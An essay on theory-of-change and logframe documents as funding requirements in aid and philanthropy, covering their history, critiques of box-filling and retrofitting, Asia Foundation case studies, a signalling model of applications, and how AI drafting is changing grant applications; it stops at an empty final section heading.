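# Theory-of-change documents as a funding requirement in aid, philanthropy and AI safety

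## What a theory of change is and how funders came to require one

A theory of change is a written account of how an organisation expects its work to achieve the result it wants, setting out each step and the assumptions behind it. Charities, aid contractors and research groups write them, often as a diagram with a page or two of text, and many funders want to see one before they pay. Two older formats do a similar job. Aid agencies have used the logical framework, or logframe, since the early 1970s, and American foundations and charities tend to prefer the logic model.

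Critics in aid and philanthropy say that people often write these documents to get through grant review, while the work goes on as before. The practice of asking for them has since spread through effective altruism to AI safety, where it raises the same question of whether they affect the work. Effective altruism is a movement that dates from about 2010, and its members use evidence and argument to look for the ways of giving money or time that do the most good. AI safety grantmakers fund work to reduce harm from advanced AI. Much of the money comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, and some grantmakers ask for a theory of change on their application forms.

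### One project in three formats

Suppose a charity wants to reduce domestic violence in a district where police officers often send victims home without recording a complaint. It plans ten short courses to teach 200 officers how to interview victims and write down what they report. The courses are the project's activities. The 200 trained officers are its output, the thing it delivers. The outcome is the change the training should cause: officers start recording complaints. The goal is less domestic violence.

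A logframe sets all this out in a matrix. MacArthur (1993), in *The Logical Framework*, describes the original as a worksheet of sixteen cells that should fit on one or two sheets of paper. For the police project it would look something like this, reading from the bottom row up:

| | What should happen | Indicator | Source of proof | Assumption needed to reach the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
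| Goal | Less violence in the home | Share of women reporting an assault in the past year | Household survey | |
| Outcome | Officers record complaints they used to turn away | Complaints recorded each month | Station logbooks | Courts and shelters act on the complaints |
| Output | 200 officers trained | Officers who pass the final test | Test papers | Station commanders tolerate higher crime figures |
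| Activities | Ten courses | Courses held | Attendance sheets | Stations release officers for the course |

The assumptions become less certain towards the top of the matrix. The charity can do a lot to raise attendance, by ringing the stations or moving the dates, but it can do almost nothing about the courts. MacArthur also argues that nobody can write a neutral logframe, because what one party treats as an assumption is another party's responsibility. If the police force filled in this matrix, the commanders' behaviour would be part of the plan, and the charity's money might appear in the right-hand column as something that could fail to arrive.

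A logic model is a chart of the same project running from left to right: money and trainers, then ten courses, then 200 trained officers, then recorded complaints, then less violence. It is easier to read than the matrix, but it usually leaves out most of the matrix's right-hand column. The charity can draw the whole chart without explaining why training would change how an officer behaves.

A theory of change has to deal with that "why". Vogel (2012) interviewed 40 people at 25 organisations for *Review of the use of 'Theory of Change' in international development*, a report for the UK aid ministry. Vogel found broad agreement that a theory of change should include at least the context, the long-term change and who benefits from it, the sequence of steps, the assumptions, and a diagram with a written summary.

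Whether the police project works depends almost entirely on its context. Officers may turn women away because they have never learned to take a statement, or because their commander's promotion depends on low crime figures. The course makes sense in the first case. In the second, the charity could train every officer in the country and see no change, and it ought to be working on the commanders or the ministry that sets the promotion rules. The logframe lists this problem in its assumptions column ("station commanders tolerate higher crime figures"), but by putting it there the charity has more or less treated it as someone else's responsibility. Vogel's interviewees complained about this. She reports that in weak logframes the assumptions column had become a place for whatever looked too hard, and that there was a "missing middle" between what projects delivered and the distant results they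 promised.

A theory of change can be short. Vogel describes how the charity CARE International helped staff on 19 peacebuilding projects to put their thinking into one sentence, in the form "if we take this action, this change will result, because of some stated reason". The police version might be "if we train officers to take statements, they will record more complaints, because they do not currently know how". The argument depends on the last clause, which a few days of talking to officers might disprove.

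In practice, people do not keep the three terms distinct. *Developing a Project Logic Model (and its Associated Theory of Change)*, from the American aid agency USAID, counts the logframe as one kind of logic model, and the logic model as a summary of a fuller theory of change. In *Understanding 'Theory of Change' in International Development*, Stein and Valters (2012) reviewed 48 documents containing guidance or substantial discussion and found no consensus on a definition. Some organisations meant little more than a longer assumptions column in the logframe. Others meant a political understanding of how change happens in a place, good enough to let staff respond to surprises. Many preferred to treat it as a variant of the logic model and reduce it to a few "if… then" statements, often without a "because" to explain the link. An applicant can therefore meet a request for a theory of change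 without explaining much about why the change should happen.

It is also hard to know which assumptions belong in a theory of change. Stein and Valters cite Albert Ruesga, a foundation executive who argued that nobody can tell in advance which of their countless beliefs about a programme will matter. That seems too strong as a reason to give up, since some important assumptions, such as the one about the commanders, are easy to think of. But it explains how a writer can list several true assumptions that pose no risk to the project and miss the one that makes it fail.

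### How the logframe became compulsory

The logframe began as a tool for evaluators. Staff at USAID wanted a way to compare what a project had done with what its planners had intended, but project papers were often vague about the intention. Gasper (2000), in *Logical Frameworks*, dates the logframe to 1969–70 and credits Leon Rosenberg and colleagues, working first at Fry Associates and then at the consultancy Practical Concepts. He traces the approach behind it to engineering, military and business planning. Later accounts often name NASA as a source too.

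USAID adopted the logframe matrix in 1971. MacArthur recounts that from that year a technical assistance project needed one in its paperwork before it could be submitted for final authorisation, and that by 1974 the agency was using the method for all its foreign assistance projects.

Other agencies picked up the logframe from joint projects with the Americans and from USAID's training courses. Canada's aid agency introduced it in 1974. The British ministry made it a compulsory part of project submissions in the mid-1980s. The German agency GTZ built a more demanding version, ZOPP, in which workshop participants analysed the people involved and the causes of the problem before drawing a matrix. GTZ made ZOPP compulsory in 1986, and by the early 1990s Norway, Denmark and the European Community had adopted versions of it. The World Bank held out longest among the big institutions. Its staff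 told British researchers in the 1980s that they disliked a "recipe" approach that could become too rigid, but the Bank adopted the logframe in the mid-1990s, at about the same time as Sweden. When Gasper surveyed the field in 2000, nearly all aid agencies used the logframe, most made it obligatory, and thousands of organisations that depended on their money had to produce one.

People have complained about box-filling for almost as long as the logframe has existed. MacArthur summarises a 1984 review by Hageboeck, who found that USAID staff completed the matrix only after designing the project and treated the assumptions casually, even though these later caused much of the trouble. In Britain, Basil Cracknell, who had helped recommend the logframe to the ministry, looked at its first year and found that some officers had added frameworks only at the final stage of appraisal. He later wrote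 that if this was all the method achieved, it "would be better discarded altogether". Gasper quotes a British official who in 1994 still described people filling in the boxes "usually at the last minute, to secure funding".

These witnesses are credible because they worked for or advised the agencies that had chosen the method. But they were mostly describing agency officials who filled in forms for their own approval committees. Gasper himself complains that surveys of the logframe relied on senior administrators and consultants and rarely asked routine users or staff in recipient countries. This early literature only partly covers what a charity does with a logframe that a donor has demanded.

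### Theory of change: from evaluators to funders

American evaluators came to the theory of change by another route. In the 1990s the Aspen Institute, a US policy organisation, brought together people working on community initiatives, which tried to improve housing, jobs and schools in a neighbourhood at once. These programmes are hard to evaluate by experiment because there are few neighbourhoods to compare and the programmes keep changing. In a 1995 chapter for the institute, Carol Weiss, an evaluation scholar at Harvard, proposed that evaluators have the people running an initiative spell out how they thought it would work, and then check each step separately.

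Her definition, which Stein and Valters quote, was "a theory of how and why an initiative works". She was willing to stop calling a link an assumption when good evidence supported it, so that effort could go into the doubtful links. She was writing about evaluation, where finding a broken link is informative, but for someone applying for funding it creates a problem with the application.

Meanwhile, the logic model was spreading through American philanthropy. In 1996, United Way of America, the national body for local charities that raise money for community groups, published a manual on measuring outcomes built around a logic model. The W.K. Kellogg Foundation published its own logic model guide in the early 2000s, and it became a standard reference for grantees well beyond Kellogg's own. The Aspen Institute later published a practical guide to theories of change and worked with the consultancy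 ActKnowledge to offer the method as a service.

The UK's Department for International Development (DFID) formally adopted theory of change in 2010 and soon built it into the business case, the document that officials write to get a programme approved. Stein and Valters attribute the approach's wider spread largely to demands from key funders, who were under pressure to show results. The older logframe stayed in use, and programme staff had to keep the two documents consistent, which is one of the checks in the checklist for judging theories of change in DFID's *Appendix 3 ToC Examples*.

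Many of those Vogel spoke to thought that theory of change had caught on because the logframe had decayed into a contractual form, and they wanted to recover the thinking it had once summarised. They felt strongly that donors should not make the new method mandatory, because it would decay in the same way. Duncan Green of Oxfam, in *Theories of change = logframes on steroids?*, recalls telling a meeting at DFID in 2012 that the ministry must not let it become a "logframe on steroids". These forecasts, mostly from people who liked the method, are evidence of what practitioners feared at the start of the British requirement, but not of its later effects. The requirement certainly did not slow the method's spread. Valters (2014), in *Six key findings on the use of theories of change in international development*, called the approach a pervasive part of development practice.

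### What aid donors require now

Britain has kept the requirement. DFID merged into the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office in 2020, and the current rules are in the FCDO's *Programme Operating Framework* (2026). The senior official responsible for a programme must ensure it has a theory of change that links activities to outcomes and impact and identifies untested assumptions. The business case should set out the key assumptions. For the yearly progress review, the ministry requires a results framework or a logframe. Projects under £250,000 get a lighter process.

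These rules bind the ministry's own staff. They affect a charity or contractor only through what the official writes into the funding agreement. The ministry also tells its staff to design programmes "for implementation, not just approval", which suggests that some had been designed just to get approved.

The European Commission still works mainly with the logframe. Applicants fill in its grant template, *Logical framework and Activity matrix* (2021), with results at the levels of impact, outcome and output, and the completed matrix becomes part of the grant contract. The phrase "theory of change" appears in the template in brackets, as another name for the logic linking the levels. The Commission's department for international partnerships, INTPA, has since issued a checklist, matched to the 2025 grant rules, that staff and partners can use to test whether a logframe is well built. An organisation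 can therefore provide the theory of change the template calls for by filling in the matrix properly.

The United States is the large exception. What USAID, the agency that invented the logframe, asked for varied from one part of the agency to another even before it closed. USAID (2022) told its country missions to design projects around key results and a high-level theory of change. *Logic Models and Theories of Change* (2023), USAID's guidance note for individual activities, strongly recommended a theory of change but did not strictly require one. The humanitarian bureau was stricter about its food security programmes and set its own requirements in USAID's *Theory of Change Guidance for Resilience Food Security Activities V2.0* (2024). The State Department took over USAID's remaining programmes in July 2025, so USAID's guidance is now evidence only of past practice.

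### The charge of ritual

The idea that organisations keep documents for show has a basis in sociology. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that many organisations have similar formal structures because those that depend on outside support adopt the structures outsiders regard as signs of competence. These structures bring legitimacy and money whether or not they improve the work. Often they fit the work badly, so managers maintain them for outsiders while staff do the work as they think best, a separation Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

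Decoupling does not require anyone to lie. In Meyer and Rowan's account, people inside and outside the organisation assume everyone else is acting in good faith, so nobody looks very closely. Close inspection would expose the gap and embarrass both parties. The theory therefore applies to funders as well as grantees, and it implies that a funder that demands the document will tend not to check what became of it. However, they argued from general observation and did not measure how often decoupling occurs.

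Under decoupling, the charity in the police example would write a theory of change with a thoughtful paragraph about station commanders and win the grant. It would then run the ten courses it had always planned, never speak to a commander, and report that 200 officers had completed the training. The funder would tick off the 200 officers and pay the next instalment.

To accuse an organisation of ritual in this sense is to make three separate claims:

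- People write the document because a funder asks for it. The evidence to look for is timing. If the charity had already settled on training courses and only then wrote an account of why training would work, it was retrofitting.
- The document does not guide the work. If it did, staff would go back to it when they had a decision to make and would revise it when an assumption failed. Oliver Bakewell and Anne Garbutt looked into this for logframes in a 2005 review for the Swedish aid agency.
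- The funder does not use it either. That would mean reviewers choosing the same projects without it, and grant managers leaving it in the file when they decide on payments or renewal.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. A charity might write its first theory of change purely because an application form required one, discover the problem with the commanders while writing it, and redesign the project. Or a reviewer might use the document to pick the project over a worse one, and the charity's staff might never open it again.

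## How applying for money shapes what the document says

The most detailed account of how aid workers write theories of change comes from research on The Asia Foundation, a non-profit with offices in 18 Asian countries. In April 2012 it began working with researchers from the London School of Economics (LSE), who examined its theories for programmes in Nepal, Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Timor-Leste. *Theories of Change in International Development* (Valters, 2014) brings together the results. It also draws on Valters's interviews with staff in each country and at DFID, workshops with the foundation, and his six months as a research fellow with it in Sri Lanka.

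DFID required the theories, funded the programmes through a flexible five-year agreement, and paid for the LSE research. Much of what Valters reports about DFID's requirement is unflattering, so the funding doesn't seem to have made his assessment favourable. The choice of organisation is a bigger limitation, because the foundation had volunteered, several of its senior people liked the method, and many of them spoke to Valters under their own names. His study is good evidence of how these documents come about in a fairly willing organisation, but not of how common each problem is.

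### Who writes it and who gets asked

Rowland and Smith (2014), in *Rebuilding State-Society Relations in Post-War States*, studied a programme in Timor-Leste that brought village chiefs together in district associations so that they could lobby a remote central government. The donor, DFID, asked for a theory of change, and the team's policy adviser wrote one with several days' help from the foundation's regional office in Bangkok. The adviser argued that stronger village councils with better links to officials would clarify the division of work between village and state, and that government services would then improve.

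The adviser wrote in English, and the team had no version in Tetun, the local language. Some staff struggled with the text. But Rowland and Smith spent eight weeks with them and found that everyone could explain the programme's aims in their own words.

Valters found that a few people, often a core of country staff, usually wrote the theory, with little input from governments, partner organisations or the people the programme served. Ramani Jayasundere, a senior adviser in the Sri Lanka office, told him that proper consultation would have prevented misleading theories. But donors asked only for a theory, not for one that reflected how local people thought change happened, so staff had little reason to spend time finding out. In a later book chapter, *Theorising Theories of Change in International Development*, Cieslik and Leeuwis describe the same bias across the aid sector. They write that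 planning tools of this kind have done more to reassure donors than to make anyone answerable to the people receiving aid.

In Timor-Leste, the foundation designed the associations in response to village chiefs and district administrators, who had asked for a joint forum during an earlier programme that USAID funded from 2008 to 2012. The chiefs influenced what the programme did, but they had no part in the explanation that the donor read.

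The lack of consultation was more awkward in Sri Lanka, where the foundation supported mediation boards that belonged to the Ministry of Justice. These boards settle disputes outside the courts. In its theory of change, the foundation claimed that they improved social harmony and relations between state and society. It had developed those ideas independently of the government, and Valters thought officials might well wonder where they had come from.

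### Writing towards the donor's goals

The foundation's claims about "state-society relations" came at least partly from DFID. Their agreement was meant to support peace by improving these relations, and the foundation justified every programme it ran under the agreement in those terms. It takes a large inference to get from a mediator settling a quarrel over land to a change in how citizens regard the state. A programme officer in Colombo told Valters that the link was an assumption, and that staff did not know how much people associated the mediation boards with the government, if at all.

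The foundation's programme in Nepal began in 2002, when panels of three local mediators started helping neighbours reach agreements. American donors paid for the early years. In 2011 DFID funded a regional study of the foundation's peacebuilding work, and the money came with a suggestion to use theories of change. *Community Mediation and Social Harmony in Nepal* (Khanal and Thapa, 2014), written by two of the foundation's staff, describes how the office then wrote a theory for a programme that was already about nine years old. The theory was that better access to justice would lead to social harmony, and then to a gradual improvement in state-society relations. The flow chart of the theory stops at justice and social harmony, and the donor's phrase "state-society relations" appears only in the text around it.

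In a post for an LSE blog, Valters reviewed 20 years of the foundation's reasons for supporting mediation in Sri Lanka. The foundation began with the ministry's two aims, which were to take cases out of clogged courts and to give people a cheap way to settle disputes. Those aims remained, but the documents written for donors kept adding others. At various times these included addressing the grievances of marginalised groups, preventing conflict and, after the civil war ended in 2009, improving social harmony. The documents added state-society relations when DFID was making them a priority. Valters warns that a programme can pass through several such narratives without changing much on the ground.

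In *Community mediation and social harmony in Sri Lanka* (2013), Valters was fairly positive about the mediation boards themselves. People who used them generally thought well of them, and the boards could settle disputes and repair relationships. But he called the wider claims about them "contextually convenient".

### What an applicant leaves out

Some things are too political to include in a theory of change, because it may become public and the host government may read it. Tom Parks, then the foundation's regional director for conflict and governance, told a conference in 2013 that the countries where it worked had drivers of change that "we simply can't write down". Valters gives the example of police reform after a war, where soft and malleable language may be the only way to get a programme approved by everyone who could block it. In the police-training example, the charity might know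 which commanders turn victims away and still have to write about "strengthening institutional incentives".

Organisations can also leave out inconvenient evidence. Stein and Valters (2013), in *Reflections on Theories of Change in International Development*, suggest asking whether the theory or the evidence came first, since an organisation can start with a conclusion and then collect support for it. They also suggest asking whether an organisation's internal theory would differ from the one it shows outsiders. The foundation's offices did cite evidence, and they admitted some uncertainty where they thought it necessary, but Valters saw no systematic approach to choosing what to include. The Philippines office, which did not have to publish its theories, comes closest to a test of the second question. Jaime Faustino, a programme director there, said the exercise had been very useful for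 clarifying what was going on, with the caveat that "we never have to publish it".

The most important thing applicants leave out is doubt about whether the project will work. Valters notes that admitting how unpredictable change is, though honest, does not inspire confidence that a programme will get results. Suppose two charities apply for the same grant to train police officers. One writes that the training will fail if station commanders punish officers for recording more crimes, and that nobody yet knows whether they will. The other does not mention the commanders. Both projects carry the same risk, but only the first charity has given the reviewer a reason to turn it down. Unless the reviewer knows enough about policing to mark down the second application, the first charity's candour hurts its chances of getting the grant.

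The pressure also builds from one application to the next. Parks (2013), in *Asia Foundation*, said that organisations like his had written more and more ambitious theories for donors, and that development programmes tended to link small projects to very large political changes. The organisations were then in difficulty when they couldn't produce evidence of those changes. Parks is easier to believe because he was admitting a fault in his own organisation, but he was also trying to persuade donors to accept kinds of evidence that suited the foundation's work better than the metrics they preferred.

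An applicant can avoid the bind by being vague. The adviser in Timor-Leste told Rowland and Smith that the theory was deliberately "abstract" and "nebulous". The stated reason, a respectable one, was that government policy on the villages kept shifting and the team needed to be free to change methods that weren't working. But the vagueness also made it hard to tell whether the methods were working, and some of the team asked for more guidance on how to evaluate the programme.

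Some people at the foundation thought candour was dangerous, but Faustino said that donors became more engaged if you told them what you did and didn't know. *Where have we got to on Theories of Change?* (Green 2015) describes a 2015 seminar at which a DFID representative asked for partnerships in which "not knowing is seen as a strength". It is hard to know how much weight to give these views, because Faustino was describing donors he already worked with, and an applicant who has never met the reviewer would be taking a bigger risk.

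### Retrofitting

In Nepal and Sri Lanka the mediation came years before the theory of change, so both are cases of retrofitting. Retrofitting isn't the same as lying, and the Nepal staff evidently believed what they claimed. Danielle Stein's country study, also called *Community Mediation and Social Harmony in Nepal* (2013), had questioned whether mediation improved social harmony, and Khanal and Thapa wrote their paper to defend the idea. They pointed to research from 2007, well before the DFID money, in which the foundation had noticed changes beyond the settling of disputes. For instance, mediators had become more confident, and people of different castes who trained together had come to respect one another more. Stein thought the wider claims came partly from field reports like these.

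Sincere belief does not make a claim true. Stein found evidence that mediation helped individuals but not that it had made whole communities more harmonious. Khanal and Thapa's reply included a follow-up survey in which 96% of disputants said they had kept to everything in their settlement. That is good evidence that the settlements last, but the main dispute was about community harmony. On that point, they argue that because broken relations cause disharmony, better relations must improve harmony. This doesn't follow if most of a district's tensions have nothing to do with the disputes people bring to mediation. They also quote David Lewis, an LSE professor, who told them there wasn't enough evidence to link the benefits for individuals to greater harmony in the community.

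Writing the theory late can be an advantage. People who have run a programme for nine years may understand better than its designers why it works, and Carol Weiss originally proposed questioning the people running an initiative about why it should work. Retrofitting is also fairly harmless when the project would deserve funding without the added goal. Cheap, lasting settlements are worth paying for where courts are slow and expensive, whether or not they improve relations between the state and society.

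Claims added to a theory of change for funders do harm when people act on them. In Nepal, Stein noticed that programme staff and mediators were repeating claims without strong evidence, which could affect mediation sessions. Khanal and Thapa give the example of encouraging a woman to stay with an abusive husband, which might serve "harmony" at the expense of her rights, and they say that the foundation trains its mediators to avoid this. Mediators need that warning more if they think their job is to produce social harmony than if they think it is to settle disputes fairly.

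Retrofitting a theory of change can also hide a reason to stop the project. If the police charity has already decided to run courses, whoever writes its theory will look for reasons that courses work and has a strong incentive to say little about the commanders.

### What the foundation's staff made of it

Faustino told Valters that the main reason for using a theory of change was that it was "the flavour of the month", but that he had since become a convert because he found it useful. He said he might go through three versions in a day as he and his colleagues argued over whether they had understood what was going on. In other offices, staff went back to their theories largely because they had to submit them to DFID. Sagar Prasai, the deputy head of the Nepal office, said he knew of no particular tool for going back to check whether a theory was right.

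Some of the benefits were modest and believable. Silas Everett, who ran the Cambodia office, described a group of young people who wanted funding for an online campaign against illegal logging. He said he would have had concerns anyway, but he asked deeper questions after working with theories of change. In Timor-Leste, a staff member told Rowland and Smith that the requirement made the team revisit why it was doing the work. The Sri Lanka office's leaders were less impressed, and thought the process would be much more solid without the donor.

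Most of the praise came from senior people and was mostly about how they thought. Parks said he had seen the process discredit bad theories, but Valters gives few details of any project that changed course as a result. The researchers found that some staff were attached to their existing ideas and partly committed to them through funding and paperwork, and that revising a theory might cause trouble with a donor. By the time of Green's 2015 account, people hoped theories of change would help agencies drop failing work sooner, but Valters had seen few signs of this.

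He drew six conclusions from the study:

1. Writing a theory of change can give staff room to question their assumptions, but the questioning may be superficial, and then both donor and organisation wrongly believe that somebody has done it.
2. Personalities matter. Whether an office uses the theory to learn, to explain itself or to get funding depends a good deal on who works there.
3. The power that donors have over the organisations they fund discourages critical thinking.
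4. The approach should put the process of thinking ahead of the finished document, and learning ahead of accountability. Staff should treat the theory as a set of hypotheses to revise.
5. A politically convenient theory can be useful for pleasing donors, reassuring a sceptical government or getting a team to agree, but it is unlikely to make anyone think harder about whether the project works.
6. If the aim is learning, people should support theories of change only for as long as they help with it. Nobody at the workshops was particularly wedded to the tool.

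The fourth and sixth are more recommendations than findings, and Valters expanded on them in a 2015 set of principles for reform. The second is probably the best supported, because offices of one organisation used their theories so differently despite having the same donor and the same requirement. This variation is also evidence that the requirement alone doesn't determine what happens.

### How much choice an applicant has

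Valters points out in his LSE post that donors also have to justify aid budgets to their governments and to taxpayers, who want concrete results as well as large effects on society. A DFID official whose department has made state-society relations a priority needs programmes that appear to improve them. The requirement also had critics among the people who had to enforce it. One DFID adviser complained to Valters that theories of change had become "another corporate stick to beat people with".

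Valters also insists that organisations can choose whether to play to a donor's story, and how far. The police charity, for example, could mention state-society relations only in its last sentence, as a possible long-term effect that it does not intend to measure, and keep the rest of the document about complaints and commanders. Duncan Green of Oxfam agreed in *The best evidence yet on how Theories of Change are being used* (2014), where he called this "wiggle room" and said that using it depended partly on an organisation's clarity and assertiveness.

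How assertive an organisation can be must also depend on money. The foundation had decades of experience in the region and a five-year agreement with flexible terms. Valters observes that rigid funding tied to short-term outputs gives staff little incentive to keep a theory flexible and up to date. A small charity that will have to close if it loses its one grant is in a much weaker position to be assertive. Green noticed in 2015 that the success stories all seemed to need exceptional people, and asked what the method would look like "where there is no Jaime Faustino".

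Green had been wondering since 2012 whether theories of change would become a form to fill in, as the logframe had. In his Oxfam post about that year's meeting at DFID, he wrote that Rick Davies, one of the participants, had reminded people that the logframe was a way of thinking before the working practices of the aid business reduced it to filling in a table. After reading Valters's study, Green thought a popular method would inevitably face pressure to standardise, but that the outcome was still open. A practitioner who commented on Valters's summary of the study on the LSE blog was more pessimistic. He had welcomed theories of change as a way to sharpen his practice, but now often used them as an alternative logframe to tell donors what they would get.

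By 2015 organisations were writing theories of change in addition to logframes, and reporting to donors on the logframes. "At end of day, we have to prioritise logframes", one participant in the seminar said, because "that's what you're being graded against". For those organisations the theory of change had not become a contract the way the logframe had. As a result, it mattered mainly when they applied for money, which is when they had most reason to write what the donor wanted to read.

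## What a grant reviewer can learn from the document

Even a funder who knows all this about how applicants write can have good reasons to ask for a theory of change. Paul Brest made the case in *The Power of Theories of Change* (2010), while he was president of the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large American grantmaker. Funders and charities both care about results, he notes, but results are often hard to measure. It is harder to check whether a youth club has improved children's lives than to check someone's mental square roots on a calculator. So for the first few years the club and its funder often have to rely on the plausibility of its theory "as a proxy for impact".

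A stated chain of causes also shows an evaluator what to measure and gives the reviewer questions to ask, such as how the police-training charity knows that officers can't take a statement.

Brest thought funders should rely on plausibility only for a short time. He approved of the Edna McConnell Clark Foundation, which expected the youth programmes it funded to move from a plausible theory and good anecdotes to comparisons with similar children outside the programme, and eventually to randomised trials. He thought the greater danger was that funders and charities would trust their intuitions for too long, because people who are committed to a theory tend not to look for evidence against it. On this account, the document matters most at the start, when the reviewer has the least evidence to check it against.

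### Schambra's objection

William Schambra of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Hewlett Foundation's staff that the whole approach was a mistake. In his speech, published as *The Problem of Strategic Philanthropy*, he criticised an example from a book by Brest and Hal Harvey. In the example, a neighbourhood centre asks a foundation for more money because demand for food and other necessities rises every winter. The centre attributes the rise to seasonal unemployment, but the foundation doubts this and tells the centre to survey its clients. The public health commissioner then suggests that the cause is flu, and they all draw up a logic model for vaccinating breadwinners.

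The model starts with 3,000 residents. Outreach workers contact 75% of them, 80% of those sign up, 60% of those turn up, and the vaccine works for 90%. That leaves 972 people protected. Schambra's final figure is 146 workers, which is 15% of 972, so the book presumably assumes that 15% would otherwise have caught flu. Those 146 workers would have lost $70,080 in wages, and the programme would cost $73,700. Brest and Harvey call this mildly disappointing and suggest that the two organisations might consider other strategies. Schambra thinks the centre has wasted months and still has no money for food.

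He was partly complaining about the burden on charities. A charity that applies to twelve foundations might go through this twelve times, because each has its own idea of a good theory. But he also doubted that anyone could chart a social problem in advance. Foundations have paid for social science for a century, he argued, and it still hasn't produced an accepted set of findings to use in a theory of change. He would rather the funder visited the centre to see whether the car park was full and whether the neighbours volunteered and gave small donations.

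The vaccine sum seems to me a poor example for his case, or at least a mixed one.

Without the arithmetic, nobody would have noticed that the programme cost more than it saved. But the centre had asked for help with food, and the theory behind that request can be stated in one line. *Strategic Philanthropy and Its Discontents*, a later defence of Brest's approach in Stanford Social Innovation Review, allows that handing out bed nets can be as strategic as investing in a malaria vaccine if the evidence is sound, so a funder need not insist that a grant address root causes.

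A full car park is good evidence that a food bank is providing food, because people would stop coming if it weren't, but high attendance at police training is poor evidence that the training works, because officers attend when their commanders send them. The further the result is from the service, the more a reviewer needs an account of the steps between them. Distant results are also the hardest to predict. Brest conceded this for groups that try to change laws or political systems, where an election can upset any plan, and he wanted funders to let such groups experiment with different theories.

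### Why nearly everyone writes a good one

Brest assumes that a plausible document is evidence of a well-planned project. A simple model in the style of economist Michael Spence's 1973 work on job-market signalling can test this assumption. Suppose there are two kinds of applicant. Planners work out the causal steps before they choose a project. Non-planners choose on other grounds and then have to write a theory to fit the project, which takes them longer.

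An applicant will write a good document if

rise in the chance of funding × value of the grant > cost of writing.

The document helps a reviewer tell planners from non-planners only if this gain is worth the effort of writing one for the planners but not for the non-planners, so that only planners write one.

Suppose a good theory of change raises an applicant's chance of winning a $200,000 grant by 20 percentage points. Writing one is then worth $40,000 on average. If drafting it costs $1,000 for an applicant who has planned the project and $4,000 for one who hasn't, both will write one, and the reviewer can't tell them apart. Drafting would have to cost the second applicant more than $40,000 to deter them.

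These costs are invented, but real ones seem to be similar in size. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How AI Can Help You Find and Win More Grants*, Galyean of the nonprofit Curious Learning estimates that a whole application takes $5,000 to $10,000 of staff time. A more serious problem with the example is that a charity has to spend the $200,000 grant on the project, so the grant is worth less to it than its face value. Even so, the two kinds of charity would act differently only if they valued the grant at between $5,000 and $20,000, which is at most a tenth of its face value.

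A funder could try to restore the difference by demanding much more detail. If non-planners always pay four times as much as planners, the funder would have to push their cost above $40,000. Each planner would then spend more than $10,000, and those who lost would get nothing for it. At that price, the twelve ordeals Schambra describes would cost over $120,000 in total.

A reviewer learns little from a good document when nearly everyone submits one. Suppose that 95 of 100 planners and 90 of 100 non-planners submit a good document. By Bayes's rule, the chance that any one of these documents came from a planner is 95 in 185, or 51.4%, compared with 50% before the reviewer opened it. A bad document is more informative, since only a third of those come from planners, but only 15 of the 200 applicants submit one.

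In the model, the document is simply good or bad, but a reviewer who knows the field can learn more from it. If she has worked with the police, she may notice that the plan leaves out the station commanders, which is a flaw in the project whether or not the applicant is a planner. Brest himself wrote that judging a theory takes "a degree of subject matter expertise". She can't rely on the applicant to point out the flaw, for the reasons that staff at The Asia Foundation gave.

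Even expert reviewers judge the same application rather differently, so an applicant's chances evidently depend a good deal on who reads it. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, studied 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The average correlation was only 0.24 between reviewers' scores and 0.38 between panel members' scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These were research proposals, and some of the disagreement may come from reviewers valuing different things.

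### Cheaper drafting

Language models have made writing easier for everyone. Galyean says that AI has cut his team's cost per application by perhaps as much as half and that the team now submits twice as many applications.

Suppose that in the example AI cuts the cost of writing a good document to $200 for planners and $300 for non-planners. Nothing changes for the $200,000 grant, because both kinds of applicant were already writing good documents. If the model is roughly right, reviewers could no longer use the document to tell applicants for large grants apart well before ChatGPT. For small grants, with the same 20-point rise, the document used to separate planners from non-planners when the grant was worth between $5,000 and $20,000. At the new costs, it does so only between $1,000 and $1,500.

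Easier drafting also makes it worth applying to more funders. Parker and Bautista, who reviewed what British charitable funders tell applicants about AI, report that many funders are getting substantially more applications, and more generic ones. The European Research Council received 7,710 applications for its latest starter grants, 60% more than the year before, and expects to fund fewer than 5% of them. Its president, Maria Leptin, said that language models let people write proposals much faster. But Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) also notes that the council had just extended eligibility from seven to ten years after the doctorate. The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026) reports that applications for the council's grants to established researchers have risen 37% since 2024, which the change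 to starter grants can't explain.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, had evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. In an August notice, NIH (2025) limited each principal investigator to six applications per calendar year. The agency will not consider an application if AI substantially developed any section of it, although applicants may use AI for limited help. If NIH detects AI use after making an award, it can suspend or end the grant. The rules took effect with the 25 September 2025 deadline.

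The cap affects few people directly. NIH said in *Apply Responsibly* (2025) that only 1.3% of applicants sent more than six applications in 2024. Under the model, though, the cap restores some of the deterrent that AI removed, because an investigator who sends a weak proposal uses up one of six chances. The ban on AI-developed text is harder to enforce. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) searched 221,425 abstracts of funded grants from NIH, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and UK Research and Innovation for words and phrases that language models overuse. Their frequency rose by 27% to 54% after ChatGPT came out, depending on the agency. At two of the three agencies it has since fallen well below its peak, and Naser can't tell whether researchers now use less AI or newer models write differently.

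Other funders allow AI drafting. The US National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH, 2025) lets applicants use it but requires them to mark any AI-generated text. Almost all the British funders that Parker and Bautista looked at accept it, with warnings about generic or inaccurate answers. Mika (2024) reported in *Where do foundations stand on AI-generated grant proposals?* that, of 527 American foundations surveyed, 10% would accept AI-generated applications, 23% would not, and 67% had not decided.

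Some funders have tried using AI to read applications as well. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that a British cybersecurity programme had used it to reject half its applicants before any human read their proposals. After a backlash, the programme agreed to reassess all the rejected proposals, according to *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026). But in 2025, 97% of the American foundations surveyed for Mika's *Will AI soon be reviewing your grant applications?* (2025) said they did not use generative AI to screen applicants or help choose whom to fund.

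### Whether good writing still predicts good work

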